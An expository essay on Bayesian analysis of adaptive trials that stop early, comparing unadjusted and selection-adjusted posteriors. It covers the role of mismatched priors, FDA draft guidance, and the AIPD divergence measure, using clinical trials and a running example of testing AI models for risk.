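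Marschner concedes that conditional inference is inefficient. In an adaptive experiment, the probability of the decisions depends on θ, so the design is not ancillary and conditioning on it discards information. His case for conditioning is narrower than that of Caruso and colleagues. He proposes treating the design and the outcomes like two studies in a meta-analysis and checking whether they agree. If they disagree, unconditional estimates can be badly biased among experiments with the same decisions, and conditional inference may be more appropriate.

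When the average is just over the boundary, the two parts of the evidence conflict, because the stop suggests a large effect and the narrow margin suggests a small one. Some conflict is expected even when nothing is wrong. If the true effect were 0.9, about 12% of the trials that stopped for efficacy at the first look would have an average of 0.9 or less. A reader who has both parts of the evidence can combine them, as the unadjusted posterior does.

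Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, a paper that questions the claim in its title, notes that the division can also apply to the prior instead of the likelihood. The adjusted posterior is then an ordinary posterior from the prior π(θ) ÷ P(d | θ), where π(θ) is the original prior. Rasines and Young interpret this as extra protection against error at values of θ that seldom lead to selection, where unadjusted estimates do worst.

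In the three-stage trial the protection is extreme. It raises the prior plausibility of a zero effect, relative to an effect of 1, by a factor of about 430, and that of a harmful effect by far more. The implied prior grows without limit as θ becomes more negative, so it is improper, and no one could hold it as a belief before the trial. It also changes whenever the boundary moves, even though moving the boundary does not change the treatment.

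### Rerunning the experiment until it stops

A better argument for the adjustment is that some ways of producing a report make the adjusted posterior exactly right. Suppose θ is drawn once from the prior. An investigator repeats the experiment on that same θ until the desired decision occurs, then discards the earlier runs and reports only the last one.

Every value of θ that can lead to decision d eventually produces a report, so the existence of a report doesn't help distinguish between these values, and the prior over them stays the same. For a given θ, the reported data follow the distribution P(x | d, θ), because the investigator discards every run that leads to another decision. The adjusted posterior is proportional to the prior times P(x | d, θ).

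Suppose the evaluator tests each of the 2,000 models from version (b) in batches of 100 until a batch has at most one failure, and reports only that batch. All 1,000 risky and all 1,000 safe models eventually get a report. About 497 of the risky models and 990 of the safe ones have a report with no failures, so 33% of the models with a clean report are risky, which is the adjusted figure.

If she instead gives each model a single batch, only 736 of the risky models get a clean report, and the risky share of the clean reports is the unadjusted 27%. The same clean report supports a different risk estimate in the first case because the risky models that failed had further chances to pass.

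An ordinary clinical trial is like the second case, because investigators don't repeat a trial on the same drug until it stops early and then hide the earlier attempts. The evaluator in the running example tested her model once and reported everything, so her decision to stop is no reason to adjust. Someone who reran a model's tests until they came out well would be in the first case.

Selective publication does not by itself create the first case either. If companies test many drugs once each and journals print only the trials that stopped for efficacy, weak drugs are less likely to appear in print. The unadjusted posterior is still correct for the printed trials, as long as the prior describes all the drugs tested.

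### Dawid's paradox and Yekutieli's reply

Statisticians had this argument about selection before they had it about adaptive trials. In 1994 Philip Dawid considered an analyst who looks at the data before deciding which quantity to estimate, such as the yield of the crop variety that looked best in a field trial. In classical statistics, the analyst must correct the estimate for this selection. Dawid pointed out that Bayesian posteriors are "already fully conditioned on the data", so they need no such correction. But he was uncomfortable with the result and suspected that it relied too much on the convenient priors in common use.

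Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked the claim with a simulation of ten drugs. The true effects came from a known normal distribution, and the measurement error had four times the variance of the true effects. In half of the 1,000 runs he picked a drug at random, and in the other half he picked the one with the highest measured effect. In theory, the expected true effect is 0.2 times the measured one. The simulated figures were 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners, so being the winner made no difference once the measurement was known.

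The result changed when Senn assumed that the ten drugs belonged to one chemical class with an unknown average effect. The other nine measurements then gave information about the class, and so about the drug with the highest measurement. Even then, once the analysis included all ten measurements, knowing that this drug ranked highest added no information.

Five years later, *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) described a case where a Bayesian does have to adjust. An experimenter takes 200 measurements of a single drug, splits them at random into ten groups of 20, and reports only the group with the highest average. The unreported groups measure the same θ as the reported one. A reader who treated the reported group as an ordinary sample would overestimate the effect. The remedy is to model the selection or, better, to obtain all 200 measurements.

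Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, turned this contrast into a general theory. He calls θ "random" if selection acts on pairs of a parameter and its data, so that rejecting a result also discards its θ. He calls θ "fixed" if selection acts only on the data and θ stays the same. The unadjusted posterior is right for random parameters and the adjusted one for fixed parameters. He says Dawid's argument tacitly assumes that the parameter is random. *Scalable methods for Bayesian selective inference* (2017), which covers choosing variables for a regression and then estimating their effects from the same data, applies selection only to the data, so its parameters are also fixed in this sense.

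The labels are easy to misapply. In Yekutieli's leading example, students' abilities follow a standard normal distribution, exam scores equal ability plus noise with the same variance, and colleges admit everyone who scores above zero. A professor predicting the ability of an admitted student who scored 1 should answer 0.5. A high-school teacher who may make predictions only for students who scored above zero should, according to Yekutieli, answer 0.10 for the same score.

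The teacher's answer is right if students retake the exam until they pass and only the passing score is kept. If everyone takes it once, the teacher is making predictions about the same students who arrive in the professor's class, so 0.5 is right for both. Yekutieli gets 0.10 because his definition of a fixed parameter gives each level of ability its full prior weight, no matter how rarely students at that level pass.

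Rasines and Young accept that the adjusted and unadjusted posteriors are each correct for their own sampling process, but they doubt that analysts can always tell which process they face, so they recommend the adjusted posterior as a precaution. As evidence, they examine how often credible intervals contain θ when its value is held fixed. In one example, θ has a standard normal prior, the measurement has variance 0.2, and the analyst reports a 90% interval only if the measurement is positive. When θ is −0.5, the analyst reports an interval 13% of the time, and the unadjusted interval contains θ in only about 57% of those cases. When θ is −1, the unadjusted interval never contains θ.

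The unadjusted intervals still contain the true θ in 90% of all the reports that appear, because such low values of θ seldom produce a report. Whether the failures at particular values of θ matter is the same question on which Mayo disagreed with Berger and Wolpert. An analyst who worries about these failures can guard against them, but the intervals will be wider and the estimates can depend heavily on results nobody saw.

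Yekutieli's simulation of 100,000 genes shows this dependence. The analyst estimates a gene's effect only if it measures above 3.11 or below −3.11. With a flat prior, adjusting for this selection lowers the estimate for a gene measured at 3.40 to 1.88. For a gene measured at 5.59, far from the cut-off, it lowers the estimate only to 5.48. But if the analyst would have ignored large negative measurements, the adjusted estimate for the first gene drops to −2.87, even though its measurement is the same and only the plan for a result that did not occur has changed.

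The same simulation also provides the strongest practical argument for adjusting. Of the 100,000 genes, 932 had measurements beyond the cut-off. Yekutieli first computed unadjusted 95% intervals for these genes, using the distribution that had generated the true effects as the prior, and 95% of the intervals contained the true value. He then used a flat prior instead, as an analyst with no prior information might. Only 65% of the unadjusted intervals now contained the true value, compared with 96% of the adjusted ones. Each gene had been measured once, with no hidden reruns, so the flat prior caused the poor coverage.

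## Third position: early stopping exposes a wrong prior

Liu and colleagues think much of the dispute about early stopping comes from priors that do not match reality, like Yekutieli's flat prior. They distinguish the analyst's prior, which is used in the calculation, from the data-generating prior, which is the actual spread of treatment effects across all the trials in a field of medicine. Stopping early does not harm posterior means or credible intervals when the two priors match, but it can when they differ, which Liu and colleagues consider the normal case.

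### Why a matching prior is enough

Imagine a very large number of trials whose true effects follow the data-generating prior, and sort them into groups so that all the trials in a group ended with the same record x. The analyst reports the same posterior mean for every trial in a group. The true effects in that group average E(θ | x), calculated from the data-generating prior. If the analyst used that prior, the reported mean is therefore right on average in every group, and averaging over all the groups gives

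E[E(θ | x)] = E(θ)

This is the law of total expectation, and it means that the posterior mean is unbiased.

The argument for credible intervals is similar. If the prior is right, the 95% interval for record x contains the true effect in 95% of the trials that end with x. A stopping rule changes how common each record is, but coverage is 95% among the trials that share any given record, so it is also 95% across all trials.

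Liu and colleagues state these results for all trials together. The grouping shows that the results also hold among trials that stopped early on a good result, where Caruso and colleagues expect the unadjusted posterior to be too optimistic.

With the wrong prior, the reported mean is usually too high in some groups and too low in others. These errors may cancel in a trial of fixed size. Early stopping changes how common each group is, so the errors may no longer cancel. Trials that stop early also have less data, so the prior has more influence on their results.

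### Fifty thousand simulated trials

To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues simulated trials of drugs that patients either respond to or don't. The control treatment had a known response rate of 60%, and a drug counted as effective if its true rate was higher. They drew each drug's true rate from a Beta(3, 3) distribution, under which about 32% of drugs are effective.

Each trial could enrol up to 100 patients, with interim looks after 40 and 70. It stopped and declared success as soon as the posterior probability that the drug was effective exceeded 0.689. Liu and colleagues chose this cutoff so that, with a matching prior and a single analysis at 100 patients, no more than 5% of declared successes would be false. They kept the cutoff when they added the interim looks, and simulated 50,000 trials for each prior.

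| Analyst's prior | Interim looks | False share of declared successes | Coverage of 95% intervals | Bias of posterior mean (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 3), matching | No | 4.6% | 0.950 | −0.03 |
| | Yes | 9.5% | 0.949 | −0.01 |
| Beta(0.05, 0.05), vague | No | 6.0% | 0.948 | −0.03 |
| | Yes | 13.1% | 0.944 | +0.53 |
| Beta(15, 15), confident and pessimistic | No | 2.4% | 0.822 | −0.01 |
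| | Yes | 3.8% | 0.798 | −0.74 |
| Beta(21, 9), confident and optimistic | No | 12.2% | 0.713 | +4.60 |
| | Yes | 26.5% | 0.692 | +5.09 |

With the matching prior, interim looks leave coverage and bias almost unchanged, as the proof requires, but they double the false share of successes. The posterior already reflects this extra risk. Many successful trials would finish far above the 0.689 cutoff without interim looks, but with them a trial stops as soon as it passes the cutoff, sometimes only just. Because the posterior is calibrated, the average probability of effectiveness among declared successes must therefore fall, from 95.4% to 90.5%. Readers will miss this change if they see only the word "success" and not the posterior.

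Zhou and Ji prove that when the priors match, the false share cannot exceed one minus the cutoff, however often anyone checks the results. Here that limit is 31.1%. The false share in the simulated trials is well below the limit, but the guarantee is weak because the cutoff is low.

Liu and colleagues also argue that interim looks generally raise the share of successes that are false. In their simulation, the number of false successes rose from about 600 to about 1,400. True successes could not grow in the same proportion, because a single analysis at 100 patients already identified most of the effective drugs. The argument depends on that high detection rate, so it applies to typical trials but not necessarily to every possible design.

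With the vague prior, coverage falls by only 0.4 percentage points. The drop is small because a Beta(α, β) prior has about as much influence as α + β patients, so the matching prior counts for six patients and the vague one for a tenth of a patient. If 26 of the first 40 patients respond, the posterior mean is 63% with the matching prior and 65% with the vague one, and the 95% interval extends about 14 points to either side. A two-point shift seldom makes an interval that wide miss the true value.

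But the same shift can change the decision. With the vague prior, 26 responses are enough to stop the trial at the first look, whereas the matching prior requires 27. Liu and colleagues worry particularly about vague priors because they are so common. In this simulation, their worry is much more justified for the decision to declare success than for the credible interval.

Confident wrong priors reduce the intervals' coverage more, but most of the loss occurs even without early stopping. The optimistic Beta(21, 9) prior carries as much weight as data from 30 patients and is centred on a response rate of 70%. Under this prior, coverage is only 71% with a single analysis, and interim analyses lower it to 69%.

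Early stopping can also make the errors from a bad prior much worse. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues looked at the median time until an event such as death. The control median was 8 months and the drugs averaged about 6, but one analyst's prior was concentrated around 10. Interim looks reduced coverage from 42% to 12% and raised the share of successes that were false from 24% to 86%. Before the trial had enrolled anyone, that prior already gave a drug a better than 99% chance of beating the control. The cutoff for success was only 64%, so early data could rarely prevent one.

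### More looks, and priors that nobody believes

The small loss of coverage with a vague prior also depends on how soon and how often the analyst checks the data. Zhou and Ji simulated trials of up to 1,000 patients in which true effects were small, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the analyst's prior had a standard deviation of 10. Coverage was 94.7% with one analysis, 93.9% with ten and 88.1% with an analysis after every patient. The share of declared successes that were false rose from 0.9% to 5.2% and then to 22.5%.

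When the mismatch was reversed, so that the true effects were widely spread and the prior was narrow, coverage was 47% with one analysis and 34% with 1,000. Yet the false share never exceeded 0.3%. A prior concentrated near zero makes it hard to declare success, so there can be few false successes even when the intervals are poor.

Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin pointed out this sensitivity in 1984. Liu and colleagues cite the pair's finding that stopping rules can distort the coverage of credible intervals when analysts use flat priors. A slightly wrong prior may do little harm in a trial of fixed size but more in one whose results determine when it stops.

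Analysts choose flat and other default priors because they are convenient or seem neutral, and seldom because they believe real effects are distributed that way. Harrell's simulation showed that posteriors are accurate when the true effects are drawn from the analyst's prior. Repeating that check with a default prior would test accuracy for a population of effects that nobody expects to encounter. With an improper prior, the check is impossible because effects cannot be drawn from a distribution with an infinite total.

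Some default priors depend on the stopping rule. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice, gives more weight to values of θ where the planned experiment would be more informative. Zhou and Ji note that using it violates the likelihood principle. The two evaluators described earlier each saw one failure in 100 tests, on the last test. Under the plan to run exactly 100 tests, the Jeffreys prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5) and the posterior mean failure rate is 1.49%. Under the plan to stop at the first failure, the prior is proportional to θ^(−1) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2) and the posterior mean is 1.00%. The stopping rule still cancels from the likelihood, so the two means differ only because the priors do.

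### If most of the models are risky

In version (b) of the running example, the evaluator gives "risky" and "safe" equal prior probability. Suppose 80% of the models she receives are risky.

| Tests, all clean | Probability of "risky" she reports | Actual share that are risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 100 | 27% | 60% |
| 300 | 4.8% | 17% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 2.7% |

Out of 2,000 models, 1,600 are now risky. About 586 of those pass the first 100 tests, as do 396 of the 400 safe ones. She stops on all 982 and reports a 27% risk for each. That implies about 265 risky models among them, less than half the actual number of about 586.

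The colleague who planned exactly 100 tests makes the same error whenever he sees a clean run, so the error comes from the prior, not from the decision to stop. But stopping early prevents the evaluator from collecting the data that would make the error unimportant. In every row of the table, the actual odds that a model is risky are four times the odds she reports, because each clean test reduces both by the same factor. That fourfold difference amounts to 33 percentage points after 100 tests and two after 500.

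A single clean run gives her little warning that her prior is wrong, because clean runs are common either way. Under her prior, 68% of models should pass the first 100 tests, and in reality 49% do. If she tested many models, she would notice that only about half passed and could revise the prior.

Medical researchers can also base a prior on earlier trials. Zhou and Ji warn that these trials are hard to combine into one distribution because treatment effects vary over time and different kinds of trial measure different outcomes. Evaluators have a similar problem if new models differ from the ones they tested before.

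A wrong prior can also make an estimate too cautious. In version (a), the evaluator used a uniform prior. If real failure rates followed a Beta(1, 99) distribution, with a mean of 1%, the correct posterior mean after 100 clean tests would be 0.5%, about half what she reported. The correct 95% upper limit would be 1.5% instead of 2.9%.

### Medical trials that stopped early for benefit

Simulations don't show how far early stopping misleads people in practice. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same 63 medical questions that did not. The measure was relative risk, the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, so a lower figure means a larger benefit.

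On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the matching trials (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the matching trials found a 20% reduction in risk, a trial that stopped early would typically show a reduction of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the matching trials showed no statistically significant benefit.

Large gaps occurred in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. After Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference. Many trials stop long before 500 events. An earlier review, *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, covered 143 trials and found a median of 66 events at stopping and a median relative risk of 0.53.

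These overestimates can affect treatment for years. Catalog of Bias' *Early Stopping Bias* describes a 2001 trial of recombinant human activated protein C for severe sepsis. The trial stopped early because the drug seemed to reduce deaths, but a later trial failed to confirm the benefit and raised concerns about bleeding. Doctors were still advised to use the drug for several years, until it left the market in 2010–11.

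Several statisticians wrote letters to the journal disputing the comparison by Bassler and colleagues. In *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) objected that the comparison sorts trials by their results. They likened it to moving the patients who did well into the treatment group and then announcing that the treatment works.

In the running example, suppose the evaluator applies her rule many times to a model with a true failure rate of 1%. The runs that stop at 100 tests all have an observed failure rate of zero, while those that continue to 300 average 1.19%. The longer runs overstate the failure rate because that group excludes runs with no failures in the first 100 tests. Comparing the two groups therefore exaggerates how far the early results are from the true rate.

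Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that bias is a property of a whole procedure and that it makes no sense to attribute it to a subset of results. They agreed that implausibly large effects are a legitimate concern. For a single trial, they recommended shrinking the estimate towards plausible values, as a Bayesian prior does. Averaging several trials has the same effect, but leaving out the ones that stopped early would create a bias.

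In reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori pointed to their second comparison, in which the average for each question included the trials that stopped early. The ratio was then 0.85, which still indicated a substantial overestimate. They conceded that neither comparison was perfect, but argued that trial reports usually give the raw estimate, so the possibility of calculating a better one does little to help readers.

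The ratio of 0.71 probably overstates the problem, for the reason Scott Berry and his coauthors gave, but a reader who takes the raw result of a small trial that stopped early at face value will still tend to expect too much. This is an argument against a flat prior, which leaves the raw estimate almost unchanged, but not against the unadjusted posterior with a good prior, because the review compared raw estimates and not posterior means.

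The number of events matters to a trial for the same reason that the number of tests matters to the evaluator. Suppose the treatments in a field centre on no effect, and about two thirds of them have a true relative risk between 0.78 and 1.28. If a trial with two equal groups reports a relative risk of 0.53 after 66 events, a prior that matches this spread moves the estimate to about 0.74. After 500 events, the same prior moves it only to 0.57. An analyst who used a flat prior would estimate 0.53 either way, which would be badly wrong after 66 events but nearly right after 500.

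### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide what to accept from companies whose priors may be wrong. Its *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026), a nonbinding draft guidance, recommends that companies specify and justify the prior before the trial. It also calls for a success criterion for each interim look that could end the trial.

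The draft allows two main ways to set such a criterion from the posterior probability of benefit. A company can choose the cutoff so that the chance of declaring a useless drug effective, across all looks at the data, stays below a limit, typically 2.5%. Or, if the prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, the company and the regulator can interpret the posterior probability directly and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Caruso and colleagues propose conditioning the posterior on the decision to stop, but the draft does not ask for this.

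Much of the FDA's advice concerns the mismatch that Liu and colleagues describe. The FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company will use on the real data, from "design priors", which generate the true effects in simulations. It wants companies to test the design under a range of plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones. It also warns that results depend more on the analysis prior when an early look makes the sample effectively small. After the trial, it wants companies to repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and report how much the conclusions change.

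The draft also permits a sceptical prior, one that gives little weight to large benefits, as an alternative to a stricter cutoff. Zhou and Ji prefer the stricter cutoff because it affects only the decision, whereas changing the prior also alters the estimate. In a trial of up to 1,000 patients with five analyses, they use two designs to limit false positives for a drug with no effect to 5%. One combines a standard normal prior with a cutoff of 98.3%, and the other keeps the cutoff at 95% but narrows the prior to a standard deviation of 0.054. After 200 patients, the narrow prior shrinks the observed effect to 37% of its size, while the standard normal prior leaves it almost unchanged.

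An evaluator could run the same kind of sensitivity check on her clean run. If she allows the share of risky models to be anywhere from 20% to 90%, the probability that this one is risky is between 8% and 77% after 100 clean tests, and between 1.2% and 31% after 300. If she cannot narrow down the share of risky models, the 8% to 77% range is a good reason not to stop at 100 tests.

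## What the KL divergence measures

A sensitivity check like the evaluator's changes only the prior, whereas Caruso and colleagues change only the likelihood. Their adaptation-induced posterior divergence (AIPD) is the KL divergence between the resulting unadjusted and adjusted posteriors. They offer it as a measure of how much interim decisions distort an analysis and know of no earlier measure of this kind.

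### From two posteriors to one number

In the notation used earlier, AIPD is D(unadjusted‖adjusted), which is the average of

ln[unadjusted(θ) ÷ adjusted(θ)]

with each θ weighted by its unadjusted posterior probability. The adjusted posterior is the unadjusted one divided by B × P(d | θ), where P(d | θ) is the design likelihood, so the ratio inside the logarithm is simply B × P(d | θ). The logarithm splits this into ln B, which is the same for every θ, and ln P(d | θ). Since B is the average of 1 ÷ P(d | θ) over the unadjusted posterior,

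AIPD = ln(average of 1 ÷ P(d | θ)) − average of ln(1 ÷ P(d | θ))

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, and the two are equal only when all the values are the same. AIPD is therefore zero if every plausible θ was equally likely to lead to the decisions that occurred, and it grows as those probabilities become more uneven.

Suppose a trial has stopped for efficacy and only two true effects remain plausible: 0.5, with an unadjusted probability of 20%, and 1.0, with 80%. The chance of stopping is 11% for the smaller effect and 70% for the larger, as at the first look of the three-stage trial. The inverses of these chances are 9.1 and 1.43. Weighted by the unadjusted probabilities, the inverses average 2.96, which has a logarithm of 1.09, and their logarithms average 0.73. AIPD is the difference, 0.36 nats, and the adjustment raises the probability of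 the smaller effect from 20% to 61%. If both effects had an 11% chance of stopping the trial, both terms would be 2.21 and AIPD would be zero, so a stop that was unlikely under every plausible effect does not by itself produce a high AIPD.

Caruso and colleagues also give an approximation to the KL divergence: half the variance of 1 ÷ P(d | θ), divided by the square of its average. It also measures unevenness, but it fails for the three-stage trial when the trial stops for efficacy at the first look, because the variance is then infinite. As θ falls, 1 ÷ P(d | θ)² grows faster than the unadjusted posterior shrinks.

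KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Caruso and colleagues put the unadjusted posterior first because a fixed-size trial would give that posterior, and they want to measure the departure from it. This choice fits poorly with their concern about unadjusted posteriors. McCulloch (1986), in *Local Prior Influence*, interprets D(P‖Q) as the loss from predicting with Q when P is the more accurate description. On that reading, AIPD is the loss from using the adjusted posterior when the unadjusted one is right.

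If the adjusted posterior were right, the divergence in the other direction would measure the information lost by ignoring the stop. For the three-stage trial that stops with an average of 1.00, that divergence is about 6 nats instead of about 1. It is so much larger because the adjusted posterior gives substantial probability to effects that have almost none under the unadjusted posterior.

### Values for the three-stage trial

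Caruso and colleagues calculate AIPD for several possible results of their trial. The table shows five results that end the trial. The last column is the adjusted posterior mean minus the unadjusted one.

| How the trial ended | Average response | AIPD (nats) | Overlap of the two 95% intervals | Change in posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look, efficacy | 1.00 | 1.04 | 32% | −0.86 |
| First look, futility | −1.20 | 0.24 | 65% | +0.25 |
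| Second look, efficacy | 0.60 | 0.35 | 51% | −0.23 |
| Second look, futility | −0.60 | 0.35 | 50% | +0.22 |
| Final analysis, success | 0.30 | 0.19 | 73% | +0.12 |

The first row has the highest AIPD because an average of 1.00 is only a little above the boundary of 0.85. The adjustment lowers the posterior mean from about 0.97 to about 0.11. It also raises the probability that the treatment is harmful from 0.03% to more than a third.

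With the boundary at exactly 0.85, B is about 5.3, so the first term of the formula is 1.67. The second term is 0.66, and the difference of about 1.0 matches the reported 1.04 apart from rounding in the boundary. More than half of B comes from effects below the unadjusted 95% interval, which have only 2.5% of the unadjusted probability. The adjustment removes most of the evidence against these effects, so the divergence depends heavily on the prior.

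Caruso and colleagues say that the other summaries in their table agree with AIPD, but they agree only roughly. The futility stop at the first look shifts the mean by 0.25 and the efficacy stop at the second look shifts it by 0.23, yet the futility stop has the lower AIPD. KL divergence measures a shift relative to the width of the distributions, and the posterior is narrower after 24 patients than after 12. The shift of 0.25 is about 0.9 standard deviations of the unadjusted posterior at the first look, while the shift of 0.23 is about 1.1 at the second.

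This dependence on width is an advantage for some purposes. Comparing means misses any change in the spread, and measuring the overlap between intervals misses the shape of the distributions inside them. AIPD responds to changes in mean, spread and shape. It also stays the same if the analyst re-expresses the effect on another scale, such as a logarithmic one, and it works for any stopping boundary, whether the designers derived it from significance tests or from posterior probabilities.

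### Comparing designs before a trial

AIPD depends on the observed result, so it is unknown before a trial begins. For planning, Caruso and colleagues define an expected AIPD. They fix a true effect, simulate many trials with that effect, calculate each trial's AIPD when it stops, and average the results. Repeating this for many true effects gives a curve, which designers can read alongside the expected sample size curve they already use.

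Caruso and colleagues apply this to a three-stage trial of a drug for major depression. The outcome is the average improvement on a standard depression scale over eight weeks, expressed in standard deviations. They compare two versions of the design under three schedules of interim looks. One version uses O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, and the other uses Pocock boundaries, which apply the same standard of significance at every look and so make early stopping easier. Both versions limit the chance of declaring a useless drug effective to 2.5% and have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.265.

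For true effects up to 0.2, the O'Brien-Fleming boundaries give a lower expected AIPD and a smaller expected sample size than the Pocock boundaries. A weak drug seldom passes their high early threshold, so the trial is nearly certain to continue, and adjusting for that decision changes little. For effects above 0.5, the Pocock boundaries do better on both measures, especially when the first look comes after a quarter of the patients. A strong drug usually clears the lower Pocock threshold by a wide margin, but its result can fall close to the high early O'Brien-Fleming threshold.

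In an earlier version of the paper, Caruso and colleagues report that when the first look comes halfway through the trial, the Pocock curve peaks at an effect of about 0.225, near its first threshold of 0.25, and the O'Brien-Fleming curve peaks at about 0.325, near its first threshold of 0.33. A designer can use these peaks to identify the drugs for which an early decision is most likely to be close.

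The overall comparison by Caruso and colleagues is less convincing. They summarise each curve by the area under it, which gives equal weight to every effect in the plotted range, however implausible, and so depends on where the range ends. Across the three schedules, the area is 13.8 to 19.5 for Pocock boundaries and 15.9 to 22.2 for O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. They recommend Pocock boundaries to designers who care about performance across all effects.

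The scale of these areas is also unclear. The curves in the earlier version peak at roughly 1.5 over effects from 0 to 0.8, so the area under either should be no more than about 1.2, yet the reported areas were 13.9 and 16.3. These may be sums over grid points, in which case only the ratio between the two designs is meaningful, not the individual figures.

Other criteria favour the opposite choice. *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026) finds that the usual Bayesian rule, which applies the same posterior threshold at every look, behaves more like a Pocock design and stops early much more readily than an O'Brien-Fleming design. The paper treats this as a fault, partly because stopping so readily makes estimates less stable, and proposes two ways to require stronger evidence at early looks.

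AIPD can favour the more aggressive design because it compares two analyses of the same data and leaves out the data that the trial would have collected by continuing. If the three-stage trial stops with an average of 2 after 12 patients, AIPD is close to zero, although the unadjusted interval is 1.7 times as wide as it would be after all 36.

Caruso and colleagues describe an AIPD of zero as ideal and associate it with a design that almost never stops early, but a design that almost always stops early also has an AIPD of zero. For example, an evaluator who planned 300 tests but always stopped after ten, whatever the results, would get the ideal score. Caruso and colleagues intend designers to use AIPD together with error rates and sample size, and they suggest a future method that would trade off AIPD against sample size while holding the error rates fixed.

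### Size, direction and the Bayes factor

The two stops at the second look both have an AIPD of 0.35, but the adjustment lowers the estimated effect after the efficacy stop and raises it after the futility stop. A high AIPD alone therefore doesn't show whether the unadjusted estimate is more optimistic or more pessimistic than the adjusted one.

There is also no threshold above which an AIPD counts as large. Caruso and colleagues acknowledge that it has "no natural benchmark" and recommend using it only for comparisons. McCulloch makes KL divergences easier to interpret by finding the mistaken belief about a fair coin that would give the same divergence. An AIPD of 1.04 corresponds to believing that the coin has a 97% chance of landing heads, and 0.35 corresponds to 85%. By this standard, both disagreements are substantial.

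A high AIPD can occur even when everything in the analysis is correct, because some trials have to end near the boundary. If true effects follow the prior used in the three-stage trial, about one in ten efficacy stops at the first look will have an average of 1.00 or less, and so an AIPD of at least about 1.04.

Caruso and colleagues suggest that a high AIPD favours the adjusted analysis. The first term of the formula is the logarithm of B, the Bayes factor between the conditional and unconditional models, and they interpret a more uneven design likelihood as stronger evidence for conditioning. But B is at least 1 whatever the data, because the conditional model does not predict the stop. If it did, its likelihood would include the factor P(d | θ), which would restore the ordinary likelihood and make B exactly 1.

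### The same AIPD, whichever posterior is right

The main limitation of AIPD is that it measures how much two analyses disagree without showing which is correct. Suppose a report describes a three-stage trial that stopped at the first look with an average of 1.00. The analyst's prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.67, as before. The table shows the average true effect among all such reports under three assumptions about where they came from.

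| Origin of the reports | Average true effect | AIPD |
|---|---|---|
| One trial per treatment, with true effects spread as the prior assumes | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Trials repeated on each treatment until one stops for efficacy at the first look, with the same spread of effects | 0.11 | 1.04 |
| One trial per treatment, with true effects centred on zero but a standard deviation of only 0.3 | 0.52 | 1.04 |

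In the first case, the grouping argument of Liu and colleagues shows that the unadjusted posterior is right, and the adjustment introduces a large error. In the second, the adjusted posterior is right because the investigators discarded the runs that did not stop. In the third, the prior is too wide and both posteriors are wrong. AIPD is the same in all three cases because its formula uses only the analyst's prior, the data and the stopping rule. Determining which case applies requires finding out how the reports came about and what real treatment effects are like.

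Trial statisticians face a similar choice with ordinary estimates. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* (Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of bias. Unconditional bias is the average error over all the ways a trial could turn out, and it is usually small for the plain estimate. Conditional bias is the average error among trials that stopped at the same stage, and it can be substantial after an early stop for efficacy.

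Some statisticians think researchers should correct for conditional bias. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) collects statements from the literature on both conditional and unconditional bias, including the argument that conditional bias matters just as much because researchers only have an estimate from the stage at which their own trial stopped.

Asikanius and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to adjust the estimate and that most trials publish it unadjusted. They do not consider conditional adjustment a good default because it reduces the bias without removing it, makes the estimate more variable, and can make a treatment look ineffective even though the trial stopped because of its benefit. They also cite Freidlin and Korn, who found that the overestimate after an early stop is usually not much larger than in comparable positive trials of fixed size.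 Freidlin and Korn consider the effect on the estimate negligible in a well-designed trial that stops after collecting at least half of the planned information.

Conditional adjustment can also fail much more severely. *Conditional bias reduction can be dangerous* (Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs, 2018) considers a trial of a treatment with no effect. The trial stops after n patients if their average response is zero or higher, and otherwise enrols n more. As n grows, the average absolute error of the plain estimate shrinks to zero. The conditional estimate, the value of θ that maximises the likelihood given the stopping decision, has an infinite average absolute error for every n.

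The infinite error comes from trials that stop with an average just above the boundary at zero. If the average is one hundredth of a standard error above zero, the conditional estimate is about 100 standard errors below zero. Halving the distance to the boundary roughly doubles the estimate's distance below zero, and results this close to the boundary are common enough to make the average error infinite. A proper prior would make these estimates less extreme. But they occur close to the boundary, where AIPD is also highest, so a large disagreement may mean that the adjusted analysis is the one that is wrong.

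### A divergence that can test the prior

An analyst can use KL divergence to detect a problem if they know what values to expect when there is no problem. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, measure how far the data move the posterior from the prior. They calculate the probability that data generated from the prior would produce a divergence at least as large. A low probability suggests that the prior and the data conflict.

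For the first 12 patients of the three-stage trial, this check and AIPD flag opposite results. An average of 1.00 has the highest AIPD in the earlier table, but the check gives it a probability of about 55%, so it is unremarkable under the prior. An average of 4 has an AIPD of almost zero, because any effect that remains plausible would have stopped the trial. Its probability under the check is about 2%, which is a reason to reconsider the prior.

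Nott and colleagues also use a calculation with the same form as the adjusted posterior. Their "partial posterior" divides the likelihood by the probability of a chosen statistic, to remove the information that statistic contains about the parameter. They do this so that a model check does not use the same information twice. They do not offer the result as a better estimate of the parameter.

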